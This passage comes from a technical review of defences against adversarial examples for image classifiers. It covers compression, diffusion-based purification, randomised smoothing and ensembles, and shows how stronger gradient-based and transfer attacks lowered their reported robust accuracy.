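| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 5.2% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 1.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 59.5% | 11.8% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 34.5% |

Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. White-box PGD through the compressor left accuracy at 78.8%, no lower than on clean images. The attack was about as effective when random numbers replaced the compressor's gradient. Räber and colleagues then trained a smooth network to imitate the compressor and used its gradient for BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 1.0%.

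With CRDR, by contrast, attacks at high realism were more effective using its own gradient than the imitation's, leaving 35.9% accuracy instead of 47.6%, so masking does not explain most of its resistance. Higher clean accuracy does not fully explain the advantage over low realism either, because the strongest attack left 56% of the clean accuracy at high realism and 35% at low realism.

But the ten-step PGD attack overstated this robustness. On a sample of 5,000 images, accuracy in the high-realism setting fell from 36.1% with ten steps to 20.8% with 100 and 19.2% with 400, a loss of nearly half. Accuracy in the low-realism setting fell from 16.2% to 7.7%, so realism still helped. For comparison, the aligned ConvNeXt-B that Huang and colleagues trained adversarially has 56.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget, and higher clean accuracy.

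Räber and colleagues conclude that realism provides inherent robustness, but some gradient masking probably remains. The loss surface was about six times as uneven with CRDR as without it, at either realism setting. Attacks on the high-realism version also worked slightly better with gradients from CRDR at a different realism setting than with its own gradients. Räber and colleagues treat the attacks' success against high-realism CRDR at large budgets as evidence that its robustness at small budgets is real. That reasoning is incomplete, because an attack with poor gradients may find an error in a large region but miss one in a small region.

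Better attacks could therefore lower the 19.2% further. Räber and colleagues did not repeat their experiments with different random seeds. They also did not test compressors based on diffusion models, which produce the most realistic images, because doing so would have taken too much computation.

### When a transformation is worth using

Transformations work best against an attacker who relies on transferred perturbations and has not adapted them to the defence. Xie and colleagues entered a 2017 competition with an adversarially trained network that randomly resized and padded each image and averaged its predictions over 30 such versions. It scored 0.924 and came second of 107 entries, while the adversarially trained network alone scored 0.773. The organisers ran every defence on the same images, produced by 156 attacks, so none of the images was optimised against this entry. The competition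 was therefore a realistic test against attackers who reuse published code, but not against those who study one valuable target.

Gao and colleagues say that randomness also hinders an attacker who can make only a few queries, but that an attacker who can make more may be able to work out the transformation and simulate it. According to Athalye and colleagues, quilting may be a stronger defence if its exact process stays secret.

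A transformation should not replace adversarial training, and any combination of the two should be tested. *Shield* (2018) did not expect its JPEG defence to be used alone. But when Räber and colleagues put high-realism CRDR in front of eleven leading robust classifiers from RobustBench, accuracy fell for all eleven.

A developer who uses a transformation should report robust accuracy against at least two attackers, one who ignores the transformation and one who optimises through the whole pipeline. Both figures should be measured over all test images, because counting only those the classifier labelled correctly before the attack can hide a loss of clean accuracy. If the transformation is random, the developer should also report how many transformed versions of an image the classifier averages over for each prediction, and how many the attacker averages over for each gradient. *Stochastic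 Security* (2020) recommends judging such a defence by its averaged output, with enough samples to make the average reliable, so that neither side benefits from chance.

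## Removing perturbations with a generative model

Learned compressors rebuild an image to save space and protect the classifier only as a side effect, whereas purification uses a generative model solely for protection. Real photographs fill a tiny part of the space of all possible images, and an adversarial perturbation may push an image slightly out of that part. If a model of natural images could move it back, an ordinary classifier could label the result. The defender would not have to retrain the classifier or guess which norm the attacker will use. This assumes that the generative model still works on inputs designed to mislead it, and that the natural image it produces belongs to the right class.

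### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend (Song et al., 2018) uses a network that predicts each pixel value from those before it. It works through the image and changes each value, within a small range, to the one with the highest predicted probability. Song et al. reported 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack they tried. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) lists its accuracy at ε = 8/255 as 9% under BPDA, an attack that treats the purifier as the identity when computing gradients.

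Defense-GAN, also from 2018, uses a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into an image. The defence searches for the list that produces the image closest to the input, and the classifier labels that image instead. This was the generative MNIST defence that kept 55% accuracy in the tests of Athalye and colleagues. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weakness of early purifiers to overfitting and to generators of limited quality. But Athalye and colleagues also found adversarial examples among the images that Defense-GAN's generator can produce. A perfect search would return those images unchanged, so a more accurate search would not have fixed the problem.

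### DiffPure step by step

Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure in 2022. It applies a diffusion model, which has learned to remove noise from images, in three steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image up to a chosen time t*.
2. Run the diffusion model's reverse process from t* back to 0. Each step removes some of the noise, and the standard version also adds a little fresh noise.
3. Classify the result.

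The first step turns an attacked image x + δ into

x(t*) = √α · (x + δ) + √(1 − α) · z

where z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The number α depends on t*. It is 1 at time 0, which leaves the image untouched, and close to 0 at the end of the process, when almost nothing but noise is left.

Suppose the defender adds noise for 100 of the model's 1,000 steps. With the noise schedule Lee and Kim used, α is about 0.90. Diffusion models usually work with pixel values from −1 to 1. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17, or 43/255. This is more than five times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows.

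This much noise hides the perturbation in any single pixel, but not across the whole image. For the linear score with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, the worst perturbation shifts the score by 0.96, while this noise typically shifts it by only 0.09 because most of its contributions cancel. The attacker's pattern therefore remains after the first step, and the reverse process has to remove it.

Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images move closer together as the noise increases. However, *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorem does not guarantee that a purified image keeps its class.

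### Choosing the noise level

The noise must be strong enough to remove the perturbation without erasing the object. Lee and Kim varied the noise from 30 to 300 steps on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell steadily as noise increased, while robust accuracy rose until about 200 steps and then fell. With the standard sampler, robust accuracy was 44.8% at 100 steps and 50.4% at 200.

*DiffAttack* (2023) also found that a moderate amount of noise gives the best robust accuracy. It offers the additional reason that a short diffusion process makes it easier for an attacker to compute gradients. Some of the apparent benefit of a longer process may therefore come from obstructing the attack.

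Other purifiers try to avoid the trade-off with guidance, which steers the reverse process towards the image that came in. Lee and Kim tested this in GDMP, a guided diffusion purifier, at ε = 8/255:

| Guidance towards the input | Clean accuracy | Under BPDA | Under PGD through the purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| By pixel values | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| By structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

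Guidance restores detail that the noise erased, which helps on clean images. On attacked images, it also restores the perturbation, because the image it steers towards contains that perturbation. A tester who used only BPDA would have missed this weakness.

### How better gradients lowered DiffPure's score

Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack. Adversarially trained networks of the same size reached about 63% at the time. Later researchers developed stronger attacks against the same defence.

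To attack the whole pipeline, PGD has to backpropagate through every step of the reverse process. Each step runs a large network, and ordinary backpropagation keeps the internal values of every run in memory. Lee and Kim could fit only 20 reverse steps into 40 GB. An attacker can get round this limit in several ways:

- The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation instead of storing the intermediate values. It is exact in theory, but in practice depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver.
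- A surrogate process removes the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps. The attacker can backpropagate through it directly, although its gradient differs slightly from that of the real purifier.
- Checkpointing stores only the image after each step and recomputes the network's internal values during backpropagation. It takes longer but gives the exact gradient if the code is correct.

The table shows estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy at the same budget. The estimate with checkpointing comes from *ADBM* (2024). The others, except the original, come from Lee and Kim.

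| Attack | How it computed the gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | Identity in place of the purifier | 81.45% |
| PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack (original result) | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| AutoAttack | Surrogate process | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT | Surrogate process | 46.84% |
| PGD with EOT | Checkpointing | 45.83% |

Replacing the adjoint gradient with the surrogate one lowered accuracy under PGD by 27.5 points. The last two rows agree closely, which suggests that the surrogate's gradient was good enough. AutoAttack, the usual test for deterministic classifiers, lowered accuracy less than PGD with EOT did, so it is a poor test of this defence. BPDA lowered accuracy the least because the identity function poorly approximates a process that redraws much of the image.

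The same correction also lowered the measured robustness of other purifiers. DISCO, a denoiser that does not use diffusion, had 47.2% robust accuracy under BPDA but 0.0% when Lee and Kim attacked it directly.

A long reverse process may not be necessary. With DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise, *ADBM* reports 41.2% robust accuracy for 100 reverse steps and 41.4% for a single step. The extra 99 steps raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points. Their main effect on attackers was to increase the computation needed to calculate gradients. The standard sampler needs more steps, since its clean accuracy falls to 17.6% with only one.

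### One run and the worst of many

These tests purified each finished adversarial example only once, but the purified result varies from run to run. Suppose an attacked image gets the wrong label in 20% of runs. A tester who purifies it once has an 80% chance of recording it as safe, while an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of getting the wrong label at least once.

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) builds this risk into both its attack and its test. In the test, an image counts as robust only if it survives all N purification runs, typically ten. The paper also identifies a weakness of EOT: different runs can be vulnerable to different perturbations, so a gradient averaged over all runs may not lead to any of those perturbations. The attack therefore concentrates on the vulnerable runs, and takes 10 to 30 iterations.

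Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in the earlier gradient code, including DiffHammer's. For example, rounding could give the diffusion model slightly different time steps during backpropagation than during purification. In guided purifiers, the code also left out the part of the gradient that flows through the guidance. After they corrected these errors and averaged each gradient over up to 128 runs on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell below 17.19% in the same worst-of-many test.

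That figure should not replace 46.84% in every comparison, because the two assume different attackers. Wang, Fu and colleagues had in mind a login system that blocks someone after about ten attempts. Kassis and colleagues reply that a spammer can retry as often as they like. If an attacker gets only one attempt, a single run is the right way to model the attack, although a tester should repeat the run to estimate each image's failure rate.

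The worst-of-many test also penalises a classifier for being unreliable without any attack. A purifier with 90% clean accuracy might mislabel many more than 10% of clean images at least once in ten runs. Testers should therefore report the same measure on clean images, to separate errors caused by the attack from those caused by the defence's randomness.

A defender can reduce the risk by purifying each image several times and taking a majority vote. Kassis and colleagues found that this gave partial protection against norm-bounded attacks. They then adapted a watermark-removal method into an attack. It changes many neighbouring pixels together in smooth, low-frequency patterns, and it defeated the majority vote too.

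*TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the low-frequency attack, both for a version of DiffPure and for a one-step denoiser. The result shows that purifiers do not protect against every subtle change. However, the attack limits how different the image looks according to a perceptual measure, not how far each pixel value changes, so the result does not measure robustness at 8/255.

Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for these failures. The diffusion model is a neural network, so an attacker who backpropagates through it optimises the image to mislead the denoiser as well as the classifier. The reverse process can then produce an image of the wrong class even if no perturbation survives it. The standard argument for purification rests on the assumption that the diffusion model is a fixed filter that returns natural images.

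### What purification does to the image

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moves an attacked image further from the original. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 distance from the clean image grew from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 afterwards, and structural similarity fell.

Liu and Wei estimated that the purifier's own random choices affect the purified image about 170 times as much as changes to the input within the attack budget. An attacker who optimises against one set of random numbers is therefore attacking a noticeably different classifier from the one that labels the image.

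In one experiment, the attacker received the exact random numbers that the purifier would use, to separate the effect of randomness from other protection. At ε = 8/255 with 100 noising steps, accuracy was 71.9% under ordinary PGD, 59.3% with EOT and 23.7% with known random numbers. The attack directions that EOT found had an average correlation of only 0.17 with those computed from the known numbers.

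*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with the same kind of test. According to Liu and Wei, accuracy in that study fell to 16.8%.

Once the random numbers are fixed, the purifier and classifier form an ordinary deterministic classifier, and PGD found no adversarial example for 23.7% of the images. A real attacker would not normally know the random numbers, so this figure underestimates how often the defence would withstand one attempt. It is more useful for judging whether the decision boundary has moved. The figure is far below the original claim, but an undefended network would have almost no robust accuracy at this budget.

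Liu and Wei trace this remaining robustness to compression. They fix the random numbers, change the input slightly and measure

compression rate = ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

where f is the purifier and η a small random change. At a rate of 0.23, a change of 8/255 reaches the classifier at the size of about 1.8/255. More noise gives stronger compression:

| Noising steps | Compression rate | Accuracy with known random numbers |
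|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.30 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.20 | 35.3% |

They could predict robustness without attacking the purifier. They measured how large a perturbation the classifier alone could withstand on each purified image, then counted the images it would still classify correctly if the perturbation were shrunk by the average compression rate. For 100 steps, the predicted robustness was 26.0%, close to the measured 23.7%. It makes sense that the prediction was slightly high, because an attacker can look for perturbations that the purifier compresses less than average.

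A generative purifier mainly shrinks variations that natural images rarely contain, and largely preserves those that turn one plausible image into another. This may be why smooth, low-frequency perturbations get through easily.

### Newer purifiers

Defenders have responded with stronger noise and better tests. Nguyen and colleagues raise the noise level so far above DiffPure's that the standard reverse process would no longer return a recognisable image. To compensate, they also pull the image at each early reverse step towards a target, which is the input shifted by a random amount between a lower and an upper limit. They stop the pull before the end of the process, because when it continued to the end, the model rebuilt the perturbation and robust accuracy was close to zero. Guidance in GDMP had the same weakness, and avoiding it depends on stopping the pull at the right time.

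Nguyen and colleagues' purifier needs fewer than 38 reverse steps, so they could compute full gradients. On CIFAR-10, it reached 90.2% clean accuracy and 59.5% robust accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255 with 20 runs per gradient. Lee and Kim's own purifier, which repeats the process eight times with different amounts of noise, had reached 55.8% robust accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues also cut the time per ImageNet image on one high-end graphics card from 47 seconds to 1.1 seconds.

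The reported record on ImageNet is less convincing. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, compared with 42.15% for Lee and Kim's purifier. But Lee and Kim measured their figure with PGD and EOT, which is usually the harder test for a purifier. On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues' purifier scored 71.1% under AutoAttack, nearly 12 points more than under PGD with EOT. Their ImageNet result is also a record only among the methods they compared. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had already measured 56.1% for an adversarially trained Swin-B at the same budget.

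Nguyen and colleagues say that their purifier does not rely on obscuring gradients. But they conjecture that extra noise helps by misleading attacks that depend on estimates from the diffusion model, which would be gradient masking. Tests with known random numbers and with repeated submissions could settle whether the purifier relies on masking, but their main experiments include neither. They also measured robust accuracy on only 512 images, so the sampling error is about two percentage points.

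The purifier in *TARO* is reportedly much more robust to the low-frequency attack than DiffPure is. It also withstood low-frequency examples made for a version of DiffPure, but that is a weaker test than attacking the purifier directly. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* proposes training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations, so that it learns to remove them instead of relying on randomness.

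Dai and colleagues smooth the attacked image and then restore its detail with a diffusion model for enlarging images. They avoid adding noise because the perturbation remains in the noisy version. In their preliminary results, about 38% of AutoAttack's adversarial examples on ImageNet stopped working when the researchers merely converted them to whole-number pixel values. As with random resizing, images that barely cross the decision boundary are easy to repair, so they are a weak test of a defence.

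Combining purification with adversarial training does not reliably help. Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of two robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. With 200 noising steps, robust accuracy fell from 55.3% to 51.5% for a TRADES network, and from 69.0% to 53.0% for a stronger one.

### One attack that works on many purifiers

An operator might hope that keeping the choice of purifier secret adds some safety. In July 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested this in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, using 500 ImageNet images that every system had labelled correctly before the attack and a perturbation budget of 4/255. They ran ordinary PGD through a simple diffusion purifier with only three reverse steps, averaging each gradient over five runs, then applied the same perturbations to other purifiers. The table gives attack success rates, so higher numbers are worse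 for the defender.

| Target | Attack ignores purification | Attack computed through a mean filter | Attack computed through the diffusion purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 100.0% | 51.4% | 87.6% |
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 100.0% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 32.8% | 100.0% | 96.2% |
| JPEG | 19.4% | 35.8% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 7.4% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 44.4% | 80.8% |
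| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 8.8% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 6.0% | 9.8% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 13.2% | 91.2% |

The last column averages 80.4%, the study's headline figure, which includes the undefended classifier. Without that row the average is 79.5%, and for the five diffusion purifiers at the bottom of the table it is 72.6%.

An attack computed through a weak purifier relies on changes that a stronger purifier removes, which is why the mean filter was a poor substitute for DiffPure. The simple diffusion purifier is much closer to the real targets, and an attacker can build one from a downloaded model. Choosing at random among the purifiers in this table would therefore add little protection.

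All the targets used the same undefended ResNet-50 classifier, and the attacker had a copy of it. The study therefore covers an attacker who knows the classifier but not the purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues correctly argue that sharing a classifier cannot fully explain the results, since the attack through the mean filter used the same ResNet-50 and mostly failed against diffusion purifiers. But their purifier experiments do not show how well the attack works when the classifier is also unknown.

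The result also casts doubt on earlier white-box tests. Lee and Kim measured 71.5% clean and 38.7% robust accuracy for DiffPure with a ResNet-50 at the same budget, so their attack overturned about 46% of correct labels. The transferred attack overturned 63.6% without using DiffPure's gradients. The comparison is rough because the images and settings differ, but a transferred attack should not normally beat a good white-box one.

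Adversarially trained classifiers shared far fewer weaknesses. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues transferred PGD examples between four robust ImageNet classifiers with different architectures, the attack succeeded 5.8% of the time on average. They found that the classifiers were sensitive to similar parts of an image, and warn that stronger attacks could exploit this. Unlike the weakness of purifiers, which has been measured, this is still a prediction.

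### Noise that gives a proof

Randomised smoothing also adds noise to the image, but its majority vote over many noisy copies comes with a guarantee that holds against every attack within a certain distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established the bound in 2019 for Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If the winning class has a probability p greater than one half on a random noisy copy, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

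r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is the point below which 90% of the distribution lies, about 1.28.

Moving the image by a distance d moves its cloud of noisy copies by d. The proof uses the overlap between the old and new clouds to limit how many votes can change. In the worst case, the winning class's share of the votes falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

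With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. On CIFAR-10, that covers only an ℓ∞ budget of 0.64/√3,072, or about 2.9/255.

A guarantee at 8/255 needs a radius of 1.74. With σ = 0.5, the winning class's share of the votes, p, would have to be at least 99.975%. The defender can only estimate p from a finite number of runs, and even 10,000 unanimous votes establish only that p is at least 99.93%, with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.6. Raising σ to 1 would reduce the required share to 96%, but few photographs remain recognisable under that much noise.

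Ordinary classifiers do badly on such noisy images. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues proposed in 2020, therefore cleans each noisy copy before the classifier labels it. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser:

1. Add noise of standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Rescale the noisy image and find the diffusion time with the same ratio of noise to image. For σ = 0.5, α is 0.5, which is about step 260 in the schedule of Lee and Kim.
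3. Remove all the noise in a single step and classify the result.
4. Repeat with fresh noise and count the votes.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* reports 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, using a pretrained diffusion model and a pretrained classifier with no further training. For images of 224 × 224 pixels, that radius covers an ℓ∞ budget of only about 0.33/255.

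The method resembles DiffPure, but its proof does not depend on the diffusion model. The decision boundary of the voting classifier is at least r away from the image for any function that receives the noisy image, even one with useless gradients or a denoiser that an attacker can mislead. A better denoiser raises p.

DiffPure's noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17 after 100 steps. If an image got the same label in 90% of runs and the defender took a majority vote, the same formula would give a proven radius of only 0.22, which covers an ℓ∞ budget of about 1/255. Any protection between 1/255 and 8/255 would have to come from the reverse process, where attacks on DiffPure have been most effective.

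Kassis and colleagues object that certification takes thousands of runs per image and that many imperceptible perturbations lie outside the guaranteed radius. Both drawbacks limit the use of certification at a budget of 8/255. It is better suited to small ℓ2 budgets and to decisions that can wait for the runs to finish.

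## Combining several classifiers

Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of one image. A defender can also combine several classifiers, in the hope that a perturbation that fools one will not fool the others. Defences do this in four ways:

- Averaging ensembles run several networks, called members, on the same image and average their class probabilities or take a vote.
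- Random switching picks one network at random to label each image.
- Ensemble adversarial training uses other networks only to produce perturbations during training, and the defender deploys a single network.
- Mixed classifiers combine a robust network with an ordinary one, mainly to recover clean accuracy.

### When averaging helps

Suppose three linear classifiers each label an image correctly with a margin of 0.5, and each has 1,024 non-zero weights of size 0.01. The size of the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that removes a single classifier's margin is the margin divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values (their ℓ1 norm), which is 0.5/10.24, or about 12.5/255. The size of the smallest ℓ2 perturbation is the margin divided by the weights' Euclidean length, which is 0.5/0.32, or about 1.56.

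The average of the three scores also has a margin of 0.5. Its robustness depends on how the weights overlap:

| Weights of the three classifiers | ℓ1 norm of the average | ℓ∞ perturbation needed | ℓ2 perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 10.24 | 12.5/255 | 1.56 |
| On separate pixels | 10.24 | 12.5/255 | 2.71 |
| On the same pixels, with random signs | 5.12 | 24.9/255 | 2.71 |

When three classifiers use separate pixels, averaging them divides every weight by three but triples the number of weights, so the ℓ1 norm stays the same. An ℓ∞ budget applies to each pixel value separately, so an attacker can fool all three classifiers at once without a larger budget. An ℓ2 budget limits the total change, which the attacker must divide among the classifiers, so the perturbation must be √3 times as long as for a single classifier.

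If the signs are random, all three weights have the same sign at about a quarter of the pixels, and their average there still has size 0.01. At the other pixels, two of the weights cancel, which leaves an average of size 0.0033. The mean size over all pixels is 0.005, so the ℓ1 norm halves and the attacker needs twice the ℓ∞ budget.

When each classifier in an ensemble uses separate pixels, a gradient attack on one doesn't change the pixels the others use, so it doesn't transfer to them. Yet the ensemble is no more robust under the ℓ∞ norm than each member alone. Low transfer between members is therefore weak evidence of white-box robustness.

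Assuming random signs also overstates the gain for real networks. Networks trained on the same photographs should agree wherever a pixel carries information about the class, and averaging can cancel only what differs between them. Diversity helps when members share the useful signal but differ in the noise that an attacker exploits. Ordinary training does not produce enough such diversity. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested an ensemble of eight ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in *DVERGE* and found that its white-box accuracy was 2.8% at ε = 0.01 and zero at 0.02.

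### Training the members to differ

**ADP**, or adaptive diversity promoting, makes the members disagree about the wrong classes. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, minimise

Σₖ L(Fᵏ, y) − α·H(F̄) − β·log det(MᵀM)

Fᵏ is the list of probabilities from network k, and F̄ is the average over the networks. H is the entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more spread out. Each column of M contains one network's probabilities for the wrong classes, scaled to length 1. The determinant is 1 when these columns are at right angles to each other and 0 when two are identical.

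Pang and colleagues used α = 2 and β = 0.5. By their formulas, with three networks and ten classes, every network at the minimum gives the true class a probability of about 59% and divides the other 41% among three wrong classes to which the other two networks give nothing. These settings slightly lowered the ensemble's error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images, from 6.78% to 6.56%, although each network alone did worse.

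ADP's weakness is that its loss involves only clean images. Even if networks differ in which wrong class they score highest on a clean image, the same perturbation can lower their confidence in the right class.

**GAL**, or gradient alignment loss, compares the members' input gradients instead. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, add this penalty to the average loss of the members:

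λ · log Σ_{a<b} exp( cos(g_a, g_b) )

Here g_a and g_b are the gradients of two members, and the sum covers every pair. The penalty is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine between any two gradients. ReLU activations make many gradient entries zero, which hinders training with this penalty. The researchers therefore used leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative values.

**DVERGE** trains each member on images designed to mislead the others. One step works as follows:

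1. Take two training images, say a dog x and a ship x_s.
2. Change the ship, within a budget, until a hidden layer of network j responds to it almost as it does to the dog.
3. Train every other network to label the altered image as a ship.

The altered image exposes features that network j uses but people cannot see, and the other networks learn not to rely on them. All the networks take turns, so their weaknesses keep changing during training. Training three ResNet-20 networks this way took 10.5 hours, compared with 11.5 hours for adversarial training and one hour for ordinary training.

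**TRS**, short for transferability reduced smooth, combines a penalty on gradient alignment with one on gradient size. For each pair of members F and G, *TRS* (2021) adds

λ_a·|cos(g_F, g_G)| + λ_b·max_{x̂} ( ‖g_F(x̂)‖₂ + ‖g_G(x̂)‖₂ )

where x̂ is any image in a small box around the training image, and PGD searches for the worst one. The absolute value favours gradients at right angles, whereas GAL also rewards opposite ones. The second term matters because gradients at right angles on the training image may line up a short distance away.

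The accompanying theorem limits how often an attack can transfer. A central quantity in the bound is

ε·B·( 1 + √((1 + S)/2) )

where B is the largest gradient length and S the largest cosine between the two members' gradients. Turning parallel gradients to right angles lowers the factor in brackets only from 2 to 1.71. Halving the gradients halves the whole expression. By this measure, the smoothing term should contribute much of the benefit, and in the experiments it contributed slightly more than the alignment term.

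### Results against transferred attacks

Yang and colleagues compared three of these methods with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using five ResNet-20 networks per ensemble. They attacked each image with 30 perturbations computed on other ensembles and counted it as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 perturbed versions correctly. The perturbation budget was 0.03, just under 8/255.

| Ensemble | Clean accuracy | Perturbations from undefended ensembles | Perturbations from ensembles with the same defence |
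|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.9% | 0.0% | – |
| ADP | 93.2% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| GAL | 91.1% | 33.3% | 9.2% |
| DVERGE | 91.9% | 55.0% | 26.7% |
| Adversarial training | 78.6% | 73.8% | – |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 83.4% | 76.6% | – |

DVERGE does fairly well against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, and it lowers clean accuracy by only two points. An attacker who trains a copy with the same method halves DVERGE's robust accuracy.

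In a three-member DVERGE ensemble, only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one member also fooled another. The rate was 60% to 70% with ADP, and above 80% between two of the three members with GAL. The rate varied more within larger ensembles. In one five-member DVERGE ensemble trained with a larger budget, 79% of the examples made on one member fooled another particular member.

*TRS* reports better results at large perturbation budgets. At ε = 0.06, its CIFAR-10 ensemble kept more than 25% accuracy against transferred attacks, while the earlier ensemble methods kept less than 6%. Yang and colleagues measured about 66% accuracy for adversarially trained ensembles at that budget, although the attacks were not identical.

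Attackers can use ensembles too. Kurakin and colleagues explain that a perturbation is more likely to fool an unknown model if it fools several substitute models. Kariyappa and Qureshi also found that an ensemble made a better substitute than a single network.

### Results against white-box attacks

A white-box attacker computes the gradient of the whole ensemble and can look for a perturbation that fools enough members at once. Yang and colleagues used PGD with 50 steps and five random starts on the same kinds of ensemble:

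| Ensemble | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ADP | 11.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 32.2% | 7.1% | 0.5% |
| DVERGE | 47.7% | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| Adversarial training | 69.6% | 59.5% | 48.5% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 73.2% | 59.2% | 42.2% |

DVERGE loses almost all of its robustness at the usual perturbation budget. Yang and colleagues expected this because the method spreads weaknesses among the ensemble's members instead of removing them. Combined with adversarial training, DVERGE is more accurate on clean images than adversarial training alone, but less robust at a perturbation budget of 0.03. *LOTOS* (2024) notes that other recent ensemble methods have also added adversarial training.

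Increasing the ensemble from three networks to eight raised DVERGE's accuracy at ε = 0.03 from 2.2% to 10.7%, but raised the accuracy of adversarially trained ensembles only from 48.2% to 48.9%. Classifying an image with eight networks takes more than twice as much computation, since every network has to run on it.

TRS did better than DVERGE in its own white-box comparison, with 50.5% accuracy against 37.1% under 50-step PGD at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.02, they had 15.1% and 10.5%. A version of TRS with only the alignment penalty had 56.1% accuracy under one-step FGSM at ε = 0.02 but 0.0% under PGD at ε = 0.01, a clear sign of gradient masking. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that ensembles with more misaligned gradients are harder to fool, but the result for the alignment penalty alone shows that misalignment at the training images is not enough for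 robustness.

The original ADP results had looked far better than the 11.2% in the table. Pang and colleagues reported 48.4% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01 for three networks, but their attack took only ten small steps. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked the published networks again in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and strengthened the attack in stages:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
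|---|---|
| Original PGD | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A boundary attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several attempts with the boundary attack | 0% |

The boundary attack starts from a badly distorted image that the ensemble already mislabels and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. PGD starts near the original and moves outwards, so the two attacks can fail on different images.

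In Pang and colleagues' results, ADP appeared more robust than an adversarially trained ensemble under the basic iterative method at ε = 0.02, with 31.0% accuracy against 27.8%, but the attacks had not converged. Nothing in the ADP loss obviously masks gradients, so an evaluation can overestimate a defence's robustness even when an ordinary attack with enough steps would reveal the error.

### Combining weak defences

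An ensemble can also combine different defences, such as several image filters. *Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2019) combined a median filter with two rotations on ImageNet. The combination correctly classified 53% of FGSM examples, compared with at most 39% for any of the three alone. But the attacker computed the examples on the undefended network, and the test used only 100 images.

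In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He et al. (2017) tested three such combinations against attacks designed to defeat them. One compared a network's predictions before and after several image filters and flagged disagreements, another combined a general classifier with specialists, and the third combined several detectors. He et al. defeated all three with small perturbations and concluded that the combinations were not significantly harder to fool than their parts. Their adversarial examples also transferred between several defences, which fits the weaknesses that purifiers share.

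*ATHENA* (2020) takes a more favourable view. It drew ensembles of two to 14 members at random from 22 weak defences, and under one version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, the error rate of the worst ensemble fell from 50% to 26%. Larger ensembles can reduce errors under a standard attack, but He and colleagues used a harder test, in which the attack was optimised against the whole ensemble.

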